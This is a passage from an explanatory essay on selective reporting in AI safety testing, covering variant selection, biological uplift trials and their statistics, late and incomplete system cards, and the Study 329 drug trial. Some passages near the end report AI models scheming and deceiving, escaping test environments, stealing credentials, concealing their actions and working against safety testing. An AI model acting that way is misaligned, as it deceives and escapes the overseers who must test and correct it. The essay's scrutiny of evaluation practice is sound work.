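
The developer can remove the bias by testing the chosen variant on 200 new prompts and reporting only that result. The variant's earlier luck does not carry over, so its new rate will average 5%. Combining the two tests would give about 3.9%, because half the data would still come from the lucky test. Reusing the old prompts would be less effective, since the variant may have won because it happened to suit them. The developer must also report the new result whatever it is, which is one reason to register tests in advance.

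Choosing among variants is legitimate when some really are safer. If one variant gives harmful responses 3% of the time and another 7%, the safer one will have the lower measured rate in more than 95% of tests that use 200 prompts per variant. The developer should then release that variant, and its measured rate will on average be only slightly below its true rate.

A new test helps only if the developer tests the version it releases. More votes on the experimental Maverick would have confirmed that people liked it, but would not have shown how the downloadable version compared. The same problem arises when a developer reports safety results from one checkpoint and releases another.

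Chatbot Arena has two safeguards that a developer's internal safety tests lack. Visitors keep voting after a model's release, so an inflated score tends to fall, whereas a safety result does not change unless someone repeats the test. The private variants on the site also answered questions from the public, so the researchers could find and count them. Outsiders cannot query variants that a developer tests internally, so they depend on the developer to disclose how many there were.

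## Biological uplift studies: choosing the measure and the threshold

A developer that tests only one version of a model must still decide what to measure and how large a result should cause alarm. In uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, developers have a lot of discretion over both decisions. Much of the published work is about biology, because developers worry that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

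In a typical study, researchers give volunteers the same tasks and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Graders who don't know which group an answer came from then score the work. The internet-only group is essential because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. The uplift is the difference or ratio between the two groups' results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

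One group will usually do a little better by luck, even if the model is useless. Researchers therefore calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. If the answer, called the p-value, is below 5%, they conventionally call the gap *statistically significant*.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which it believed was the largest study of this kind so far. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each cohort access to GPT-4, making four groups of 25. The experts given access used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students given access used the standard version and spent some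 of their time trying to get round its refusals, so their results may understate how much the model could help them.

Every participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI compared the groups on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. Two cohorts, five tasks and five measures gave fifty possible comparisons.

On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The other measures showed no clear benefit. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive.

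None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each needs a p-value below 0.5%. But OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because it would not have needed a correction.

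The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to this footnote, arguing that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and then report whichever one worked. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate. The group with GPT-4 did better in nine of the ten comparisons of accuracy. Marcus concluded that OpenAI had understated the risk, probably by accident.

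The correction does guard against false positives. If a model is useless and researchers run ten independent tests at the 5% level, they have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. With fifty tests the chance is 92%. Anyone who wants to know at which particular stage GPT-4 helps should therefore use some correction. But whether it helps overall matters more for deciding whether the model is dangerous, and on that question Marcus has the better argument. Walsh (2024), summarising the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI claims this in its footnote only for total accuracy.

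Total accuracy is a natural choice for the main measure, but OpenAI doesn't mention recording that choice beforehand. Readers therefore can't tell whether it was the main measure from the start or was picked from several afterwards. Marcus called for a larger follow-up study of experts with a single preregistered test, which would have removed the doubt.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, since a small average gain might matter little if nobody came close to success. The counts rose for almost every task, but the increases were not statistically significant. Marcus objected that the threshold was arbitrary and discarded information. He also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without, and called this a fourfold increase. But only five experts reached that score, and if GPT-4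 made no difference, at least four of the five would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time by chance.

Marcus's other calculation also overstates the evidence. The experts with GPT-4 did better by this measure on all five tasks, which he compared to getting five tails in five coin flips, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks. If random assignment had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have done better on every task.

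OpenAI published the average gains, the footnote and a warning that its sample could reveal only very large effects. It also reported results for other thresholds, so this was not concealment. But it put the reassuring phrase in the summary and the footnote at the bottom of the page, and Bloomberg, in a report that Marcus quotes, told readers that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk.

### When the developer hopes to find nothing

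A drug company testing whether its product works wants a significant result, so strict significance thresholds and corrections for multiple comparisons help protect patients from useless drugs. A developer testing whether its model is dangerous would rather find no effect, as would a drug company checking its own product for side effects. In these tests, strict thresholds and corrections favour the company, as do small samples and high pass marks, because they all make a real effect easier to miss. OpenAI itself wrote that standard statistical methods are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in a test for danger a missed effect may be far more harmful.

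A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a model raises people's average score on a ten-point task from 5 to 6, and individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 2 × √(2/25), or about 0.57 points. To be significant at the 5% level in a test for improvement only, the measured difference must exceed 1.645 standard errors, or 0.93 points. The measured difference will be centred on the true gain of one point, so it will exceed 0.93 points only about 55% of the time.

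The table shows how other choices change the approximate chance of detecting the same one-point gain.

| How the developer analyses the task | 25 people per group | 100 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, as the only test | 55% | 97% |
| Average score, corrected for ten comparisons | 21% | 83% |
| Average score, corrected for fifty comparisons | 9% | 67% |
| Share of people scoring at least 8, as the only test | 27% | 66% |

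The model is the same in every row. A developer that ran the small study and corrected for fifty comparisons would miss this real improvement about nine times in ten, and could truthfully report that it found no significant effect. The table gives the chances for one particular task. If the model helps with many tasks, a study is more likely to find a significant improvement in at least one of them, so OpenAI's failure to find any is somewhat stronger evidence than the table suggests.

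A small sample does not by itself indicate bad faith. OpenAI limited the number of participants partly because everyone who takes part in such a study learns something about a dangerous subject. Other early studies were even smaller. In one, the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan imaginary attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

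Developers' reports would be more useful if they stated how large an effect the data rule out. In the example above, a measured gain of 0.25 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the true gain could be as high as 1.4. A regulator could require this upper figure to be below a limit set in advance. A small study would then hurt the developer, because its wide margin of error would push the upper figure above the limit. Drug regulators use similar reasoning when a company claims that its product is no worse than an existing one.

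### Anthropic's ratio

Few developers had published an uplift trial by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic ran that trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times.

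Anthropic's analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times, and the level that would add significant risk at 5 times. The result, 2.53 times, was below the limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to be sure and released the model with its stricter "ASL-3" protections. Other tests, including three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists, had also raised its concern. A developer looking for reassurance could instead have relied on the result being below the limit, or emphasised that every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, and that it might relax the protections later.

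The numbers support that caution. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of 2.86, above the limit. A three-point difference could easily arise by chance in a group of ten or fewer. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points for each average. Reading those margins as standard deviations makes the averages most precise, and even then the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.8 to 3.6.

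The control group's score also limits how large the ratio can be. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score with Claude would have been a 4-times uplift, below the 5-times level. If the internet-only group had scored 10%, a score of 50% with Claude would have reached it. A developer that judges danger by a ratio is therefore less likely to reach its threshold when its control group does well. Judging by the difference in points would apply a different test to the same data.

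In the same card, Anthropic is less cautious about a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which it released with its ordinary protections. Participants scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, using an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the final model. As with Llama 4, the published score came from a different version than the one released, but this time the developer explained the difference itself. Anthropic added that it did not expect further testing to change its decision.

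Anthropic leaves some biological thresholds and results out of the card because it considers them too sensitive to publish, but it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. Researchers have since proposed reporting standards for chemical and biological tests.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Written plans may be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to complete five tasks with harmless materials. In one group, 76 people could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

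The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval is wide (0.24 to 2.62) because only nine participants succeeded.

The team had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and chose a sample size that would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the 6.6% success rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

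Other results favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they also estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

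Someone could reassure the public by quoting the 5.2% and 6.6%, which show that people with AI did slightly worse, or alarm it by quoting the 1.42. They could also cause alarm by quoting the result for people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, among whom AI users did significantly better at growing cells (79.7% against 62.5%, p-value 2.5%). The researchers did not correct for testing four tasks separately, and a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 1.25%, which this result does not meet. The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the primary outcome does, but the researchers chose it after they knew how the trial had gone. It suggests that the models may have helped participants a little and probably did not triple their chances of success.

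Opus 4 was among the models available in this trial, where novices with AI completed laboratory work about as rarely as people without it. In Anthropic's study, novices using Opus 4 wrote plans that scored two and a half times as high as plans written without it. Both results may be right, because the participants and tasks differed.

### Which measures were fixed in advance

Of the three studies, only the laboratory trial had a public, dated plan. Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome before participants began work. They registered a detailed analysis plan later, but before they learned which group each participant was in. OpenAI's paper and Anthropic's account of its trial mention no registered plan. Either company may have chosen its measures internally beforehand, but outsiders can't check.

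Hong and colleagues made two changes to their registered plan. They replaced the statistical test because it is unreliable when successes are as rare as they were in this trial. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for one of the core tasks to a fifth of its original level, explaining that they had given participants too little of one material to reach the original mark. They disclosed both changes and made them before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group. That distinguishes these changes from the outcome switching in Study 329, a trial of an antidepressant in teenagers.

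The Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of leading AI developers, helped fund the trial, and staff from several of those companies advised on its design. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, and readers can check the analysis against the public plan.

### Newer trials

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its 57 novices answered biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer, in some cases over many hours. The headline result is that people with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than people without it. That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high, or a gain of about 12 percentage points. All three figures fit the same data,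 and the summary uses the odds ratio, which makes the effect look largest.

Zhang and colleagues mostly work at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Researchers who study a danger may have an incentive to find it, so developers are not the only ones who may prefer the striking figure. However, even the smallest version of the result is large, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. The result most likely differs from the laboratory trial's because answering questions on a screen is closer to what chatbots do well.

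Amazon researchers and outside partners have tried to settle these choices before seeing the data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for who should take part, which threats to cover and what counts as "material" uplift. In the researchers' trial of a model before release, one group planned an imaginary attack with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. This design separates the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. The researchers confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

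Rules set in advance can still favor one result. Gupta and colleagues limit participants to people with a little relevant education, but in OpenAI's study experts gained more than students. Gupta and colleagues also count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A model can therefore pass in any field where the study had too few participants to detect the help it gave.

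## Late, missing and incomplete system cards

Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had published cards with their models, and that Google never used the word "safety" in its announcement.

Google had promised to publish such reports. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three sets of voluntary commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to report on every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include the companies' safety tests, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, Google committed to a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reports on what advanced systems can and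 cannot do. In Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its safety testing, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

Google DeepMind told Fortune on April 2 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), appeared on April 16. In it, Google said that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family, once the models are generally available. It also said that it would report separately on tests for dangerous capabilities and that one such report was "coming soon". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Gülen (2025) reported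 that experts found key safety details missing. Google published a longer version on June 27, three months after the model's release.

The public could already use the preview model in March, and the White House pledge, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, covered all major public releases. Google's policy of waiting for general availability therefore doesn't justify the delay, as it would if the preview had been a private trial.

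In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This was new information, since Google had not answered Fortune's question about government testing in April. But the lawmakers had complained about publication, and Google's reply would still be true if the institute had tested the model only after release.

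In 2025, other developers also published system cards late. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after launching it. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not publish a card until August.

By their own accounts, Google and xAI had safety test results while they were publishing none. This does not establish selective reporting, because nobody outside the companies knows whether they would have published sooner if the results had been better. The delays still mattered because journalists and customers often judge a model in its first days, and those who judged Gemini 2.5 Pro then had Google's performance scores but no safety results.

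### A count of missing results

The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, had looked for published safety results for 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis found a result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of the releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

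The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release and what counts as a result. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in ten sizes and published results only for the largest, the researchers would count one release with results and nine without. The share of model families with some published result is therefore probably higher than 3.6%. But the researchers were lenient about what counted as a result, accepting even a single figure for toxic language. They found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a leading text model covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

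SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies by these percentages, because companies name and count their versions differently. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count shows that published results are rare in China but not how much rarer they are than elsewhere.

The firm's most important warning was that a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek, one of the nine companies, says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. SemiAnalysis did not count such general statements because they contain no result for a named model. Outside bodies also test Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that a state-affiliated research institute has run since April 2024, mostly without naming the models in its published results. Colville writes in *If Chinese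 AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests.

An outsider needs evidence that a test took place to show that a company withheld the result. Hendrycks supplied such evidence for Grok 4. DeepSeek's statement is weaker evidence because it describes the company's general practice rather than a test of a particular model. For most of the 813 releases, there may be no such evidence. The developers may never have tested some of those models, which would not be selective reporting but could be more dangerous.

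### What full-length cards leave out

A developer can publish a long card on time and still leave out what readers need to interpret the results. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, is a checklist for finding such gaps. Its first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) about chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, ask, among other things:

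- what threat a test is relevant to, and what score would suggest danger or rule it out
- how many questions the test has, what one looks like and how the developer graded the answers
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards and instructions
- how many runs the developer made and how uncertain the score is
- how well human experts do on the same test
- what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

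*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, scoring each benchmark separately. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each report at least partly met. It also includes two details from the reports' results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures.

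| Report | Published | Criteria met at least partly | Human experts' score on the virology test | Labelled margin of error on the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 16 | 11 of 20 for one benchmark, 8 of 22 for another | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | May 22 | At most 11 of 23 | Yes | No |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 27 | At most 5 of 19 | No | Yes |

For 16 of 23 criteria, the researchers found at least one report that met the criterion at least partly. No report met any of the other seven. None included an example question from a benchmark, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

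Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, a reader told that the model did about as well as experts or better would get a very different impression from one told only that it somewhat outperformed the last model.

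OpenAI's report on o3 contains a subtler example. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no more capable. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct choice. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the two models.

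It would be unfair to call this cherry-picking, because SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report came out. OpenAI also replaced multiple-choice questions with harder open-ended ones in a different benchmark and explained the change clearly. But an unchanged score is reassuring only if the test could still have shown a difference.

The omissions in the three reports look more like a lack of common practice than a common effort to mislead. Google left out human scores but included margins of error, while its rivals did the reverse. Developers also have little to gain from hiding an example question. But some of the omissions favour the developer, whatever their cause, including the missing human scores in the Gemini report.

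Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies' reports against their own standard. To limit bias, they had two people score most of the benchmarks independently, settled disagreements as a group and invited each company to object. A more important limit is that they chose reports that were among the most detailed available and excluded companies that had published too little to compare. Their sample therefore reflects the best reporting in spring 2025 more than the industry as a whole, and they thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

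### Runs, settings and versions

Readers can sometimes work out part of what a developer has left out, such as a score's margin of error, if they know the number of questions. The Opus 4 card includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model would get 60% of such questions right in the long run, its score on this test would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. That margin covers only the luck in which questions the developer happened to include. Readers need results from several runs to learn how much the score changes when the same model takes the same test again.

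A reader also needs to know how the developer combined the runs. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If the developer gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success, the reported success rate will be about 89%. One card could report 20% and another 89% for equally dangerous models. In a capability test, reporting the best attempt makes the model look more dangerous, which is the cautious choice when an attacker could also keep trying. The same method would make the model look safer in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

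Test settings are harder to reconstruct from outside. Scores can change with the wording of the instructions, the software tools available to the model, and the amount of computing allowed for each answer. Testers who get any of these wrong will usually underestimate what a model can do, so a low score may reflect either the model's limits or too little effort to draw out its abilities. All three reports in the STREAM comparison gave at most a partial account of these choices, so readers have to trust the developer's judgement that it tried hard enough.

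The model version tested is the easiest of these details to state, since it takes only one sentence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records whether developers ran their final safety tests on the version they released. Some said they had, while the entry for others is "Not Mentioned". These other developers may well have tested the released version, but readers cannot rule out a mismatch like the one with Llama 4.

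### Results with and without safeguards

A reader who knows exactly which version of a model was tested still needs results from before and after the developer added safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish both sets of results and that most published only one. Anthropic had reported on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, without showing how well the ordinary versions refused. Google had reported results only for the ordinary version of Gemini 1.5. OpenAI reported both sets for o1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

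Bowen and colleagues illustrated the difference by testing four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
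|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The first column of results alone would suggest that o1 and GPT-4o are equally dangerous, although GPT-4o refused far less often. The second column alone would put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 had much more knowledge to give an attacker who got round its refusals. A developer has a reason to prefer the second column if its model has a lot of knowledge but reliably refuses, and the first if its model has little knowledge but rarely refuses.

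The case study supports the argument for publishing both kinds of result, but the survey of companies is out of date. The post, from July 2025, describes the Deep Research system card as still to come, although OpenAI had published it months earlier. Some developers have since reported both, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 5 on covert influence campaigns.

### Bad news under a reassuring headline

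By 2026 some cards were so long that a developer could publish a result without many people reading it. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, ran to 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review by a regular reader of system cards, says that at this length "you have to say 'okay sure'" and skip parts.

Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The sharpest criticism in its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concerns results that Anthropic did publish. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at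 resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. The researchers say that Anthropic reported these declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and they consider this the clearest case of the model looking better than the evidence justified.

The charge is partly right. Most readers do not finish a 319-page document, and those who stop at the headline will miss the declines. But the charge is weaker for the self-harm result, because Anthropic mentions that decline in the card's own summary. Simula's summary reports the seven-fold increase without a baseline, so it could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%.

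Simula also objected that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the results depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found the same problem in the cards from OpenAI and Google, and similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave more information than the other two about how its models compared with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details about the leaks.

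Anthropic limited Fable 5's usefulness for building rival AI systems. The first version of the card said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage that a forum reader copied on the day of release. A user who ran into the limit would therefore get weaker help without knowing why. An outside researcher who had not read the card could have tested the limited model and reported that Fable 5 was bad at AI research. Anthropic soon replaced this safeguard with one that passes the affected requests to an older model, and recorded the change in a revised version of the card, *Claude Fable 5*.

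### Cards that report bad results

Developers have sometimes published results that embarrass them. In the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had advised against releasing an early version of the model, even inside the company, because it was so prone to scheming and deception. Anthropic wrote that it had since largely fixed the problem. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview went further, and *Overview*, an independent summary of the card, lists cases in which earlier versions of the model escaped restricted test environments, stole credentials and deliberately concealed what they had done. Anthropic argued in the card that the model was its best-behaved so far but also posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

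Publishing these findings is evidence of candour, because a developer that publishes only good news would have left them out. That evidence is limited, though, because the findings concern versions that Anthropic did not release. A company can present a failure in an early version as a problem it found and fixed, which makes the released model and the testing behind it look better. Withholding the findings may also have been riskier because Apollo, an outside organisation, knew the result.

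OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor is more impressive because it concerned the model OpenAI was launching and appeared at the front of the card. It is also hard to see as advertising. A frightening result in a hacking test may show customers how capable a model is, but reasoning that is harder to check is not a selling point. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly reported "increased uncertainty" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

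A developer that publishes three failures may have had three or thirty, and readers can't tell which. Developers have less room to choose what to disclose when an outside tester writes its own report. For example, the day after publishing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems, to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

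### The reasons for leaving things out

Developers have good reasons for keeping some material private. A detailed test question about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and a full description of how testers got past a safeguard could help others get past it too. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information on these grounds. But many of the details that developers are meant to report under STREAM, such as the number of runs, the margin of error and the name of the checkpoint, carry little such risk.

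When publishing an item in full would be dangerous, developers can often remove only the dangerous parts. OpenAI published questions from its 2024 uplift study with the sensitive parts blacked out. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer could also show the full details to an independent organisation, which would then state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. STREAM accepts such statements in place of the details. Readers then have to trust the outside organisation, but they don't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

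Another worry is that published test questions will end up in training data, so that later models score well because they have seen the answers. This is a strong reason not to publish a whole test, but it hardly justifies refusing to publish a single example. Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold test settings, since the techniques that get the best performance from a model may also be valuable in its products. Independent review could help here as well.

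Saving space is a poor reason to leave a number out of a system card. In a card of more than 300 pages, a table listing each test's version, settings and number of runs would add a few pages, which hurried readers could skip. The summary has to be short, but a developer can keep it fair by giving large declines the same prominence as large improvements.

Lack of time can explain a late card better than an incomplete one. Testing before a release can be rushed, and writing a clear report of the results takes more time. But Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, so it could have published a plain table of scores in March and the explanation later. It could also have delayed the release. STREAM asks developers to state how long they had to interpret their results before deployment, which would at least tell readers when a company was rushed.

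## Study 329: outcomes changed after the trial

Lawsuits forced a drug company to hand over its documents on Study 329, its trial of an antidepressant in teenagers. Readers can therefore compare the published results with the trial's plan and with what the company's staff wrote privately about them. They can seldom do the same for an AI developer's system card. The drug failed on every measure of benefit in the plan, but in 2001 the researchers reported that it was "generally well tolerated and effective". Their successive drafts show how they reached that conclusion.

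### The plan and the results

SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil in America and Seroxat in Britain. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) describes how the company tested it on adolescents. Between 1994 and 1997, twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18 with major depression. They were randomly assigned to take paroxetine (93 patients), an older antidepressant, imipramine (95), or a placebo (87). Identical capsules were meant to keep patients and doctors from knowing who was taking what. The main phase lasted eight weeks, and patients who improved could continue for another six months.

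The plan named two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. One was the average fall in patients' scores, and the other was the share of patients who "responded", meaning their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. Its secondary outcomes included two other ratings of depression, three questionnaires about daily life and self-image, and the number of patients who relapsed.

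After eight weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Response rates were 67%, 59% and 55%. Neither these differences nor those on the secondary outcomes were statistically significant.

The trial was large enough for this failure to be informative. Its planners wanted an 80% chance of detecting a four-point advantage over placebo, which they considered big enough to matter to patients. Paroxetine's observed advantage was 1.6 points, and the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 3.9. Paroxetine may therefore have helped a little, but probably not by as much as four points.

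In an internal position paper of October 1998, two months before the first draft of the article, the company's staff acknowledged that the trial had failed on its primary measures. They wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state on the drug's label that efficacy had not been demonstrated. The company decided to publish Study 329 but not a second trial in teenagers, which had also failed. After the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* published the position paper in 2004, GSK replied that it drew "an inappropriate conclusion" and was inconsistent with the facts.

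### How the outcomes changed

Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, reconstructed the changes from documents released during a class action against the company. The table shows the eight efficacy outcomes they list from the plan alongside the eight in the published article. The p-values compare paroxetine with placebo.

| Measure | In the plan | In the 2001 article | p-value |
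|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total Hamilton score | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
| Response (Hamilton score halved, or 8 or below) | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
| Depression scale from a diagnostic interview | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Average rating of overall improvement | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Daily functioning questionnaire | Secondary | No | 0.15 |
| Self-perception questionnaire | Secondary | No | 0.54 |
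| Sickness impact questionnaire | Secondary | No | 0.46 |
| Relapse | Secondary | No | 0.24, in favour of placebo |
| Remission (Hamilton score 8 or below) | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| Depressed mood item on the Hamilton scale | No | Yes | 0.001 |
| Depressed mood item in the interview | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| One of the top two ratings of overall improvement | No | Yes | 0.02 |

The researchers dropped four planned outcomes on which paroxetine had shown no significant benefit and added four on which it had. They had tried at least 19 extra outcomes, and the four added outcomes were the only significant ones among the 27 known to Jureidini and colleagues.

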